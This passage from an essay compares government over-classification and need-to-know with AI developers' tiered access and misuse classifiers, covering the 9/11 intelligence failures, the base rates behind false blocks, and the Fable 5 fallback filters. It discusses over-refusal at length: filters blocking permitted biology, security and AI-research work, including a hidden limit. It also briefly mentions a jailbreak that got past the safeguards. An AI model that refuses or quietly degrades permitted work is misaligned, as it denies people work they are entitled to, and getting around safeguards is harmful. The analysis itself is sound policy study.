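Joining OpenAI's Daybreak does not entitle a customer to have its data deleted, but the customer can arrange that separately. OpenAI requires an additional setup, called Private Safety Processing, for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber and store no data.

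A security officer in a special access program may know about an employee's foreign travel, relatives and debts but not exactly what the employee read, whereas a developer that retains data can reconstruct exactly what a user asked but knows little about the user's life. The retained records are useful after an attack and can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. However, a security team has to trust the developer with details of its own weaknesses, which helps explain why some organizations want an exemption from retention. Exemptions remove some of the evidence that this kind of control depends on.

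The companies' sanctions are much weaker than the government's. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic can respond to a suspected violation by warning the customer or by slowing, limiting, suspending or ending their access. It can also remove a customer from the verification program at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to agree to a cyber abuse policy that prohibits work beyond the permission they were given, even if that work would otherwise be legitimate.

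Losing access could seriously hurt a testing firm that has built its business around these models, but it would matter much less to a criminal who lied to get access and already has what they wanted. Ordinary hacking laws can still send people to prison for attacking computers, whereas the Espionage Act punishes the disclosure itself, even if no one uses the information.

### The same approach in biology

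OpenAI uses vetted access in biology too. It limits GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, to organizations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It also sponsors access for trusted developers building defenses against biological threats, and extends access to selected US and allied government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). One early participant screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones.

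### Private companies as gatekeepers

Developers argue for tiered access partly because they lack a good alternative. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. Safeguards must also be precise enough to stop attackers without blocking the people who repair software. Waiting for better safeguards would have left defenders without the model, while a general release would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day. Selective access gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models spread.

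They seem to have used that time. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, Claims Journal reports, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 as critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. OpenAI rightly points out that finding and reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and these figures only count flaws found. Even so, it is hard to believe that defenders would have been better off without the models.

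The objection is that two companies now decide which defenders get these cyber models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access to Mythos Preview, the first model in the family. A security firm with access may be able to find flaws and build products that its rivals can't. OpenAI and Anthropic also make money from the models they ration. Helton found it unclear whether Anthropic's controls came from concern about safety or from a wish to avoid liability for attacks. Both motives could be present, and either would lead to much the same checks.

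In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in the summer of 2026 by the British defense and security think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, including the vetting of experts. Her complaint is about accountability, and she asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what people can do if they are denied access.

Anthropic has since answered part of this. Its October rules list the evidence that each kind of red team needs, set target times for most decisions and let applicants reapply after a week. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and companies outside the program can benefit from products and services that run on Mythos. OpenAI publishes its tiers and the general factors it considers, but much less about what evidence is enough.

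Recourse for rejected applicants is still the weak point. Intelligence agencies can appeal against one another's refusals to share. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply or try OpenAI, but neither company's program rules offer an appeal to an outside body.

Giving the decision to a government would not necessarily make it fairer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its general-release counterpart, Fable 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers because it would have been difficult to separate foreign nationals from the rest. The government later lifted the controls, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. A hospital in Lyon that relied on the model would have found a government order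 no easier to challenge than a company's refusal.

Hurel's RUSI article is largely about this kind of state control. She wants governments and companies to agree on published standards for access, based on established principles such as need-to-know and time limits. She concedes that standards bodies are slow, and suggests starting with a shared vocabulary and minimum rules on disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic would still make the individual decisions under common standards, but a rejected applicant could at least compare the decision with a rule that the company had not written alone.

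## The September 11 attacks and over-classification

Hurel wants access standards for AI to borrow the need-to-know principle from government. The principle's weakness is that somebody has to judge in advance who will need a piece of information. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, documented this weakness in its final report of July 2004. The CIA held facts about two of the hijackers that FBI agents needed, but the agents did not know the facts existed and so could not request them.

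### What the CIA knew about two hijackers

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA watched Mihdhar at a gathering of al Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. It did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist, and on January 15 both men landed in Los Angeles. In March the CIA learned by cable that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in its Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but nobody acted on it.

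A year later, the FBI was investigating al Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in Yemen. An informant shared by the FBI and the CIA looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and was 90 percent certain it showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. That connected Mihdhar to one of the FBI's main suspects. But the informant spoke almost no English, and the FBI agent who worked with him relied on the reports the CIA circulated afterwards. The identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which the agent could not see.

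On June 11, 2001, FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing met in New York with an FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", and a CIA analyst, "Dave". Jane showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why anyone had been following these men. She had found National Security Agency (NSA) reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, which the agents already knew from an earlier case. The reports carried a notice that they could not be shared with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not tell them about the link. Dave knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad, but nobody asked him and he didn't volunteer the information. He said later that a CIA analyst was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information.

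Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

The search began only in late August, after another FBI analyst, "Mary", reviewed the old cables in her free time. Jane asked the New York office to find Mihdhar but labeled the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. When one of the Cole agents wanted to join the search, she told him the rules excluded him. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The office gave the job to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

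The Commission thought a bigger and better search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. But it also thought investigators would have needed luck to find them in time, and it doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to get into the country.

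### Which barriers had to do with secrecy

The obstacles were controls on distribution, which work much like compartments and originator control. The CIA kept the identification of Khallad in reports that only its own staff could read, and the NSA's notice was still attached to its information when Jane received it. Classification levels played little part. The New York agents could have been told about Mihdhar's visa without declassifying it, and marking the cables Confidential instead of Secret would have made no difference.

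Another barrier was "the wall," the FBI's name for a set of legal rules that kept intelligence investigations apart from criminal ones, partly to stop prosecutors from using intelligence wiretaps to get around the stricter requirements for a criminal warrant. Jane thought the wall kept the Cole agent out of the search for Mihdhar, but the Commission concluded that she had misunderstood it. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with him. Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the wall on Justice Department memos from 1995, but the Commission's staff called this an oversimplification in a monograph, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. The government kept that monograph secret after releasing the staff's three others.

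The remaining barriers were organizational. In January 2000 the NSA could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database, but it saw its job as answering requests, and no one asked. At the CIA, the desk officer who had followed the Kuala Lumpur meeting moved on to other work when the trail went cold. The head of the al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what should be done. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient with no attending physician.

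Wider access would therefore have removed only some of the obstacles. Mary could read the cables, but she still needed four weeks of spare time to find the important ones. Several of her colleagues had opened the March 2000 cable when it arrived and seen nothing important in it.

### The case for sharing

The Commission objected that need-to-know treats accidental disclosure as a greater danger than a failure to share. The Commission considered this a leftover from the Cold War and wanted a "need-to-share" culture instead. Agencies would separate the facts in each report from the sources and methods behind them, and circulate the most shareable version first. They would keep their own databases but let other agencies search them. A reader who needed more detail could ask for it, and the network would grant or refuse the request under set rules and record who had asked.

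With such a system, an agent in New York could have searched for Mihdhar's name and found the visa without learning how the CIA knew about it. ODNI adopts part of this idea in its current rules for originator-controlled intelligence by telling agencies to separate facts from sources.

The Commission's best evidence that sharing intelligence works came from December 1999. Jordan had arrested 16 terrorists who were planning bombings around the millennium, and a US customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks, intelligence reached airport managers and local police who had never seen such material, and the government worked together. But the arrests prompted the sharing, so the sharing can't be credited with them. People were also already nervous about computer failures at the new year. The episode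 is good evidence that shared information makes people watchful, but weaker evidence that it stops attacks.

The Commission accepted that spies were still a real danger. Agencies widened access over the following years, which helped Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, leak hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010.

### Why officials classify too much

The Commission also said security rules encouraged over-classification, which means classifying information that does not need to be secret, or classifying it at too high a level. According to OODA Loop (2004), the Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, told reporters that half of the classified documents he had read did not need to be classified. This was his own impression, based on the files the Commission had requested, but he had no agency's interests to protect.

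An earlier commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, had studied over-classification and reported in 1997. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot see. As the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts, the Moynihan Commission found a "culture of secrecy" so entrenched in the executive branch that only Congress could change it. The commission recommended a law that would allow classification only where officials could demonstrate a need, but Congress largely ignored the recommendation.

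Incentives offer a simple explanation for this culture. Suppose an official writing a memo cannot decide whether one paragraph is Secret. If she wrongly leaves it unmarked, she may face an investigation, lose her clearance or, in a bad case, go to prison. If she wrongly marks it Secret, probably nobody will ever mention it. Under the executive order, she should leave it unclassified when she has significant doubt, but everything else about her situation pushes her to classify it. The 9/11 Commission observed that agencies risked sanctions for sharing, faced none for failing to share, and never had to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much. A similar imbalance can lead AI developers to over-block, or refuse requests that their own policies are meant to allow.

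The government has tried to correct this through performance reviews. Since 2009, agencies have had to rate employees who work heavily with classified information on how well they handle it. Many agencies had still not added this rating to their reviews, according to ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*.

Our official could look for an answer in her agency's classification guide, but it may not help. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found eight deficient. Two had no proper signature or did not name the right authority, and one did not say when the secrecy should end. One agency had a compliant guide, but ISOO could not find a single employee there who used it or had even heard of it. Four officials at that agency had the authority to make original classification decisions but had not made one in nearly 15 years.

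### How one decision becomes hundreds

Officials then copy each decision, right or wrong, into new documents. In fiscal 2004, agencies reported 15,294,087 of these derivative decisions and 351,150 original ones, or about 44 to one, according to ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. By fiscal 2017, the ratio was about 840 to one, because original decisions had fallen by more than 80 percent while derivative ones had tripled.

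Some of that growth may come from changes in counting. ISOO warned in its *2000 Report to the President* (2001) that the move from paper to electronic records was making the old sampling methods obsolete. A classified email that goes to ten people and draws five replies can produce many derivative decisions without anyone learning a new secret. ISOO found an example of this in fiscal 2024, when one agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most of which turned out to be replies and forwards.

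The trend still casts doubt on an obvious remedy, letting fewer people create secrets. Agencies cut the number of officials with original classification authority from 4,007 in fiscal 2004 to 1,661 in fiscal 2024. That may have improved the original decisions, but it did not slow the copying.

Copying also makes mistakes hard to undo. ISOO's inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34 percent. Most were paperwork errors, which do not prove over-classification. But the most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. If an agency later decides that one of those sources should never have been Secret, nobody can tell which documents relied on it and should change.

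Nobody knows whether over-classification is growing. ISOO's director wrote in its *Report for Fiscal Year (FY) 2017* that the system "keeps expanding", but that was the last year with a government-wide count. The cost figures are hardly more informative. The National Archives put the cost of the whole system at more than $18.39 billion a year in the same period. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in fiscal 2023 and $983 million in fiscal 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting.

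### How well the correctives work

The system has four main ways of correcting itself.

Most historically valuable records lose their classification after 25 years, whatever end date an official chose, unless an agency obtains an exemption. This rule released almost 75 million pages in fiscal 2000 alone. Exemptions and agencies' reviews before release cause delays. The National Archives cannot declassify another agency's records, so it sends them back to that agency, which may refer parts of them to several more. In fiscal 2018 some offices were still copying such records and mailing them to one another. Agencies also lost track of what they had released and sometimes ruled later that the same information must stay secret.

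The 9/11 Commission's own records are an example of over-classification. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, reported in May 2026 that 17 of the Commission's interview transcripts were still classified, along with its 7,000-word summary of the president's intelligence briefings before the attacks. The Commission had wanted these records released.

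Software may help with the volume. By June 2024, the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for release.

Anyone authorized to hold a classified document can formally challenge its classification. The Federation of American Scientists reported that employees filed 954 challenges in one year in the mid-2010s and that about 17 percent succeeded, down from over 40 percent the year before. In fiscal 2017 the success rate was 8 percent. The decline could mean that officials were classifying more accurately or that reviewers had become stricter, and the figures can't show which. The low number of challenges is more informative, because a thousand a year is tiny compared with tens of millions of classification decisions, and most came from a few agencies. An employee who files a challenge has to tell colleagues that they made a mistake, and gains nothing personally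 if she is right.

Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a particular document, and if it refuses twice they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, ODNI and the White House. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part and upholding the agencies on the other 7. People presumably appeal where they think the agency's case is weakest, so these results don't show that most secrets are unnecessary. Still, the panel disagreed, at least in part, with about four out of five decisions that the agencies had defended.

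The panel is also slow. Those 33 documents came from 14 appeals, and about 1,200 more appeals were waiting. The panel closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, so at that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the queue. One of the appeals it decided dated from 2014 and concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the panel released every page.

ISOO can examine an agency's guides, training and documents, but it conducted only five on-site inspections in fiscal 2024. It sends its findings and suggested corrections to a senior official at the agency. Agencies also periodically review their own guides, which led them to cancel 221 of 2,865 in fiscal 2017.

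The most promising results came from agencies that changed their classification guides. ODNI removed every Confidential-level decision from its guide, which made it easier to share information with state and local officials. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began to require that each original decision include a written justification, a description of the damage that disclosure would cause, and an unclassified paraphrase of the secret. The paraphrase is especially useful because colleagues can pass it on. Fixing an original decision also fixes the hundreds of later decisions that copy it, whereas a challenge or an appeal usually deals with one document at a time.

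### Proposals for reform

Congress has made small changes so far. The Sensible Classification Act, which became law in December 2023, created training on classification and added staff to the Public Interest Declassification Board (Defense One, 2024). Six months later, its sponsors wrote to the administration to ask what progress it had made (Cornyn, *Cornyn Leads Intel Committee Colleagues in Urging Biden Admin to Implement Declassification*, 2024). A more ambitious companion bill stalled. It would have limited classification to 25 years, allowed it only where the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest, and charged agencies according to how much they classified (Defense One, 2023).

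Harper revived several of these ideas for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026. She proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and cash awards for employees who successfully challenge classification decisions. Agencies would have to audit what they spend on secrecy, publish the total and put 10 percent of it into declassification. The National Archives could release older records in its custody without sending them back to agencies. The penalties and awards seem the best targeted, because they would give an official a reason to leave a paragraph unclassified. But they depend on measuring over-classification, which the government currently can't do.

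The Public Interest Declassification Board made over-classification and common standards its priorities for 2025. For 2026 it wants a modern, centralized system for managing classified records. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) asked the president in August 2025 for investment in staff and technology, and said that much of the government's information was still on paper.

The Pentagon, by contrast, has asked Congress to let the defense secretary exempt "controlled unclassified information" from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. This label covers material that is not secret but that agencies must still protect, such as personal data or a contractor's designs. If Congress agreed and also made classification harder, officials could use this label to withhold some of the records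 they could no longer classify.

### The case for caution

Officials who classify too much have a reason beyond timidity, because they can later release a secret they kept needlessly but cannot take back one they released. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported the alarm when President Trump gave his appointee Bill Pulte that freedom. A former official warned that careless releases could ruin tools for breaking into foreign computers, damage relations with allies or get people killed.

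A reader may also not see why a fact is dangerous. Suppose a report says that a foreign minister plans to resign, and the minister has told only one aide. The report then identifies the aide as an American informant, even though the news looks harmless and will be in the newspapers within a week. The official who classified the report knew about this danger, which an outsider demanding its release probably doesn't see. This is a good reason to give weight to the judgment of the agency that collected the information.

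Irreversibility is a weaker reason to keep facts from other cleared officials. Most of the danger in such cases comes from revealing how an agency learned something, and agencies can often remove those details before sharing the rest, as the 9/11 Commission proposed. The argument from irreversibility also depends on delay doing little harm. That is usually the case when a historian requests papers on Laos, but the New York agents needed to hear about Mihdhar's visa before July 4.

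Caution can also become less effective when officials apply it to everything. In 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart warned that if the government classified everything, careless or cynical people would disregard the system. An official who sees "Secret" stamped on a cafeteria schedule will take the marking less seriously when it protects an informant's name.

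## AI safeguards that block legitimate work

An official who needlessly classifies a cafeteria schedule as Secret inconveniences a few colleagues, but when an AI developer builds the same kind of mistake into a safeguard classifier, the classifier repeats it whenever someone asks a similar question. For a popular model, that could be thousands of times a day.

The classifier's job is close to derivative classification. Experts write a guide to what the model should withhold, and the classifier applies it to millions of requests that the experts will never read. An engineer marking a manual can look up the guide, but the developer trains the classifier on labeled examples based on the guide, so it learns only an approximation. When the classifier blocks a harmless request, either the guide covers too much or the classifier has misapplied a sensible guide.

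### A nuclear filter made from a shareable list

Government weapons experts supplied the guide for one of Anthropic's filters. In April 2024, the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment for dangerous answers. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes its purpose as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

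Because NNSA could not hand over its secrets, it wrote a list of indicators, signs that a conversation concerns building a weapon and not nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explains that NNSA kept the list at a classification level that it could share with the company. The list was something like a classification guide with the secrets left out, and Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier.

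NNSA could not reveal classified details, and Anthropic did not want to expose its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated many more like them, some harmful and some harmless. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked them against the right answers. The partners then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

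The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, so about three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. A set of 300 would contain only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 200 would still flag none of those 80 about two-thirds of the time. The test was good evidence that the classifier could handle clear cases, but it was far too small to establish a false-alarm rate for ordinary use.

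When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

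In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) reported a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. Anthropic promises that Claude won't help build a bomb, and she called that promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to protect.

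Khlaaf is right about classified designs that Claude has never seen. Her argument is less convincing about unclassified physics and engineering, which a model can explain to someone who would have struggled with the textbooks. NNSA's testers can best judge how much such explanations would help a bomb-maker, but outsiders can't fully check their judgment because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. If the explanations wouldn't help at all, every false alarm does harm without any benefit.

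### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something.

Suppose a developer receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It will therefore block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 50 blocks is correct. The numbers are invented, but most blocked requests will be harmless whenever harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

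Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a big difference:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Better detection improves this ratio much less. If tightening the filter to catch all 100 harmful requests doubled the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the filter would stop five more harmful requests and block another 5,000 harmless ones.

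At the original settings, the developer blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one, which could still be worth it. Few people would object if the harmful request might help someone start an epidemic and a wrong block only gives a student a slightly worse answer. The case for blocking is weaker when the harmful request would lead to a minor hack and one of the blocked users is trying to repair a hospital's server.

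Developers can also add a second check. Anthropic has described a design in which a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that takes more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the example, suppose the second classifier flags 95 percent of the harmful requests it receives and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The developer then blocks about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Compared with blocking everything the first classifier flags, this lets five more harmful requests through and spares about 4,900 harmless ones.

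### Fable 5's broad filters

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Only a week earlier, it had said that it lacked the safeguards to release a Mythos-level model to everyone. It was able to release Fable 5 largely because it accepted less precise filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

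The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier detected such a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Most users would rather have an answer from Opus than a refusal, so mistakes inconvenienced them less, and Anthropic could draw the boundary more cautiously.

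In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the filter because the new model could do much more practical science. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell and outperformed specialized software without training for the task. Scientists need this skill to design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

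Legitimate and dangerous biology can look very similar. The developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, started by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company refined the filter.

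Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with AI research, at first without telling users when it did so. It reversed this policy within days after a backlash from researchers (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). A hidden limit is worse than an open refusal because a researcher who gets a poor answer may blame the idea instead of the filter. Anthropic still blocks a narrow set of AI development tasks, but it now shows users when the model has switched.

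### What users ran into

The safeguards hindered security workers and biologists the most. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect "high fallback rates" even though Fable 5 can assist with routine security tasks. Anthropic also does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development.

The filters check everything the model reads, including search results, files and its memory of earlier conversations, so they can also affect people who have asked nothing suspicious. A hospital administrator who asks for a summary of a folder might be switched from Fable 5 to Opus because one document mentions a toxin. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the same passage may trigger another fallback if it is still in the context. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets no substitute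 answer unless its developer has set up a fallback.

Over-blocking can make a model harder for outsiders to evaluate as well as harder to use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations that test models professionally could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered instead. Others withheld their private test questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping users' data for 30 days.

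Software developers have also reported blocks on ordinary questions about servers and system configuration, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site. These reports are plausible because an administrator fixing a security hole uses much of the same vocabulary as an attacker exploiting one. But nobody had counted them, so they can't show how common the problem is.

### Rewriting the guide

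In August 2026 Anthropic changed its biology classifier, which has a written "constitution" of rules for what to block and what to allow. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier with new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology, and it gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. Anthropic still blocks it from answering many questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and sends those questions to the newer Opus 5. Scientists who need more can apply for vetted access.

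The improvement came mostly from a better guide. Even a classifier that followed the June rules perfectly would have blocked nearly every biology student. ODNI similarly made information easier to share by removing a whole level from its classification guide.

For the same reason, a count of classifier errors would understate how much legitimate work the filters block. If a virologist can't use Fable 5 to study a vaccine, that isn't strictly an error, because Anthropic means to block that work. The company also keeps what it calls a safety margin by blocking requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. The classifier therefore blocks requests in doubtful cases, which is the opposite of the government's written rule but close to what officials often do.

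The margin does not shrink steadily. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened it for cybersecurity because the model had become better at hacking. Anthropic also improved the classifiers, so they produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.2, which followed in November, also has strong cyber and biology filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer that improves its models and filters at the same time may therefore keep blocking about as much legitimate work as before.

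Anthropic has started using information about customers to reduce mistakes. On Opus 5 and 5.5, it considers "a range of account trust signals", which might let it treat an established hospital differently from an account opened that morning. This is also a weak form of clearance that customers never applied for, and they may not know how they scored.

### What the published figures count

According to Anthropic, fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback at launch. That is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrong fallback, since it includes the blocks that Anthropic intended. Even so, up to 50,000 in every million sessions could have included a fallback, and most of those users were probably not planning an attack.

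The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. If 2 percent of sessions involve biology and the filter interrupts all of them, the overall rate rises by only two percentage points, but biologists can hardly use the model.

The 85 percent reduction is a more useful measurement because Anthropic compared two versions of the same filter. But it is a relative figure. If the old filter caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, the new one would cause about 150, and some unknown share of those would be mistakes.

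By September 2026, Anthropic's filters had their lowest false-positive rates in biology, distillation and AI development, which implies a higher rate for cybersecurity. Anthropic cites this ranking to explain why it charges for requests in those three categories even when it blocks them before the model produces any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. Anthropic does not charge for early blocks in other categories. A biology student whose harmless question triggers the filter may therefore pay for the refusal and again for the answer from Opus.

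None of these figures measures the share of harmless requests that the filters wrongly block in everyday use. The example used 0.5 percent for this share, which largely determines whether wrong blocks outnumber correct ones by two to one or by 50 to one.

### Whether competition pushes back

One might expect competition to prevent over-refusal, the AI equivalent of over-classification, because a company whose models refuse too much can lose customers to a rival. An official who classifies too much doesn't face that risk.

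On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic promised to narrow the model's filters. It also offered a fallback instead of a refusal, and within two months it had removed most of the biology fallbacks. Government agencies have rarely corrected themselves so quickly.

But blocking too little can also do a developer serious harm. The government's order of June 12, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers, followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic lost some goodwill and perhaps some customers by blocking legitimate requests, but a single jailbreak kept the whole product off the market for nearly three weeks. An executive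 would therefore have good reason to prefer a wide safety margin.

Competition is also weakest in the fields that filters block most broadly. A customer can leave only if a rival offers a comparable model that will do the work, and OpenAI restricts advanced cyber and biology work too. A company that earns little of its revenue from biologists can block nearly all of their questions without losing much money.

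In November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The wording suggests that he was more worried about harmful requests getting through than about harmless ones being blocked.

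For the general public, a pause has the same effect as a filter that blocks every request to the new model. In June, Anthropic chose a crude filter over a delay, so that most people could use Fable 5 while biologists waited. In November, it chose the delay. That makes sense if the new models are dangerous in more areas, or if the company no longer trusts a crude filter to work. Better classifiers would therefore help legitimate users both by reducing wrong blocks and by getting new models to them sooner.

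Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A single day's trading is weak evidence, particularly since Amodei announced other measures at the same time, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish a company for caution.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that caution can be a competitive advantage. He writes that some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in adopting it. He also concedes that commercial competition can drive a "race to the bottom". Competition discourages companies from refusing harmless requests, but it also gives them a reason to answer harmful ones.

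Private companies therefore also tend toward caution, but unlike most classification officials, they face pressure from users who complain. That pressure is stronger when more users are affected. Hospitals, software firms and students are numerous enough to get a filter changed, while a few hundred virologists may have to wait for vetted access.

### Measuring and undoing mistakes

A company can count its filters' errors more easily than the government can count its classification errors. Anthropic keeps the traffic from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It can also run the same requests through an old and a new classifier and compare the results. ISOO, by contrast, no longer has even a government-wide count of classification decisions.

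It is hard to tell which blocks were errors. A request for the toxicity of a compound may come from a pharmacist or a poisoner, and the wording won't always show which. Anthropic invites users to report wrong blocks, but attackers can report blocks too, and many legitimate users will rephrase the question or accept the answer from Opus instead. Government reviewers face a similar problem when they must guess what harm releasing a document would have done.

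An AI filter is also much easier to correct than a classification decision. When Anthropic retrains a classifier, the new boundary applies to every later request, and nobody has to find and re-mark old documents. The company can tighten a filter just as quickly, but it can't take back a dangerous answer the model has already given. This gives a developer some reason to start with a strict filter, provided it loosens the filter later.

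Most of the figures on Fable's filters come from Anthropic, so users mostly have to trust the company's account of how well the filters are working. ISOO, by contrast, inspects agencies from outside and publishes the embarrassing results. Anthropic has recently given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its own employees have. These evaluators mainly look for dangers, but with that access they would also be well placed to measure how much harmless work the filters block.

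## Leaks by people with access: Jack Teixeira and Claude Mythos Preview

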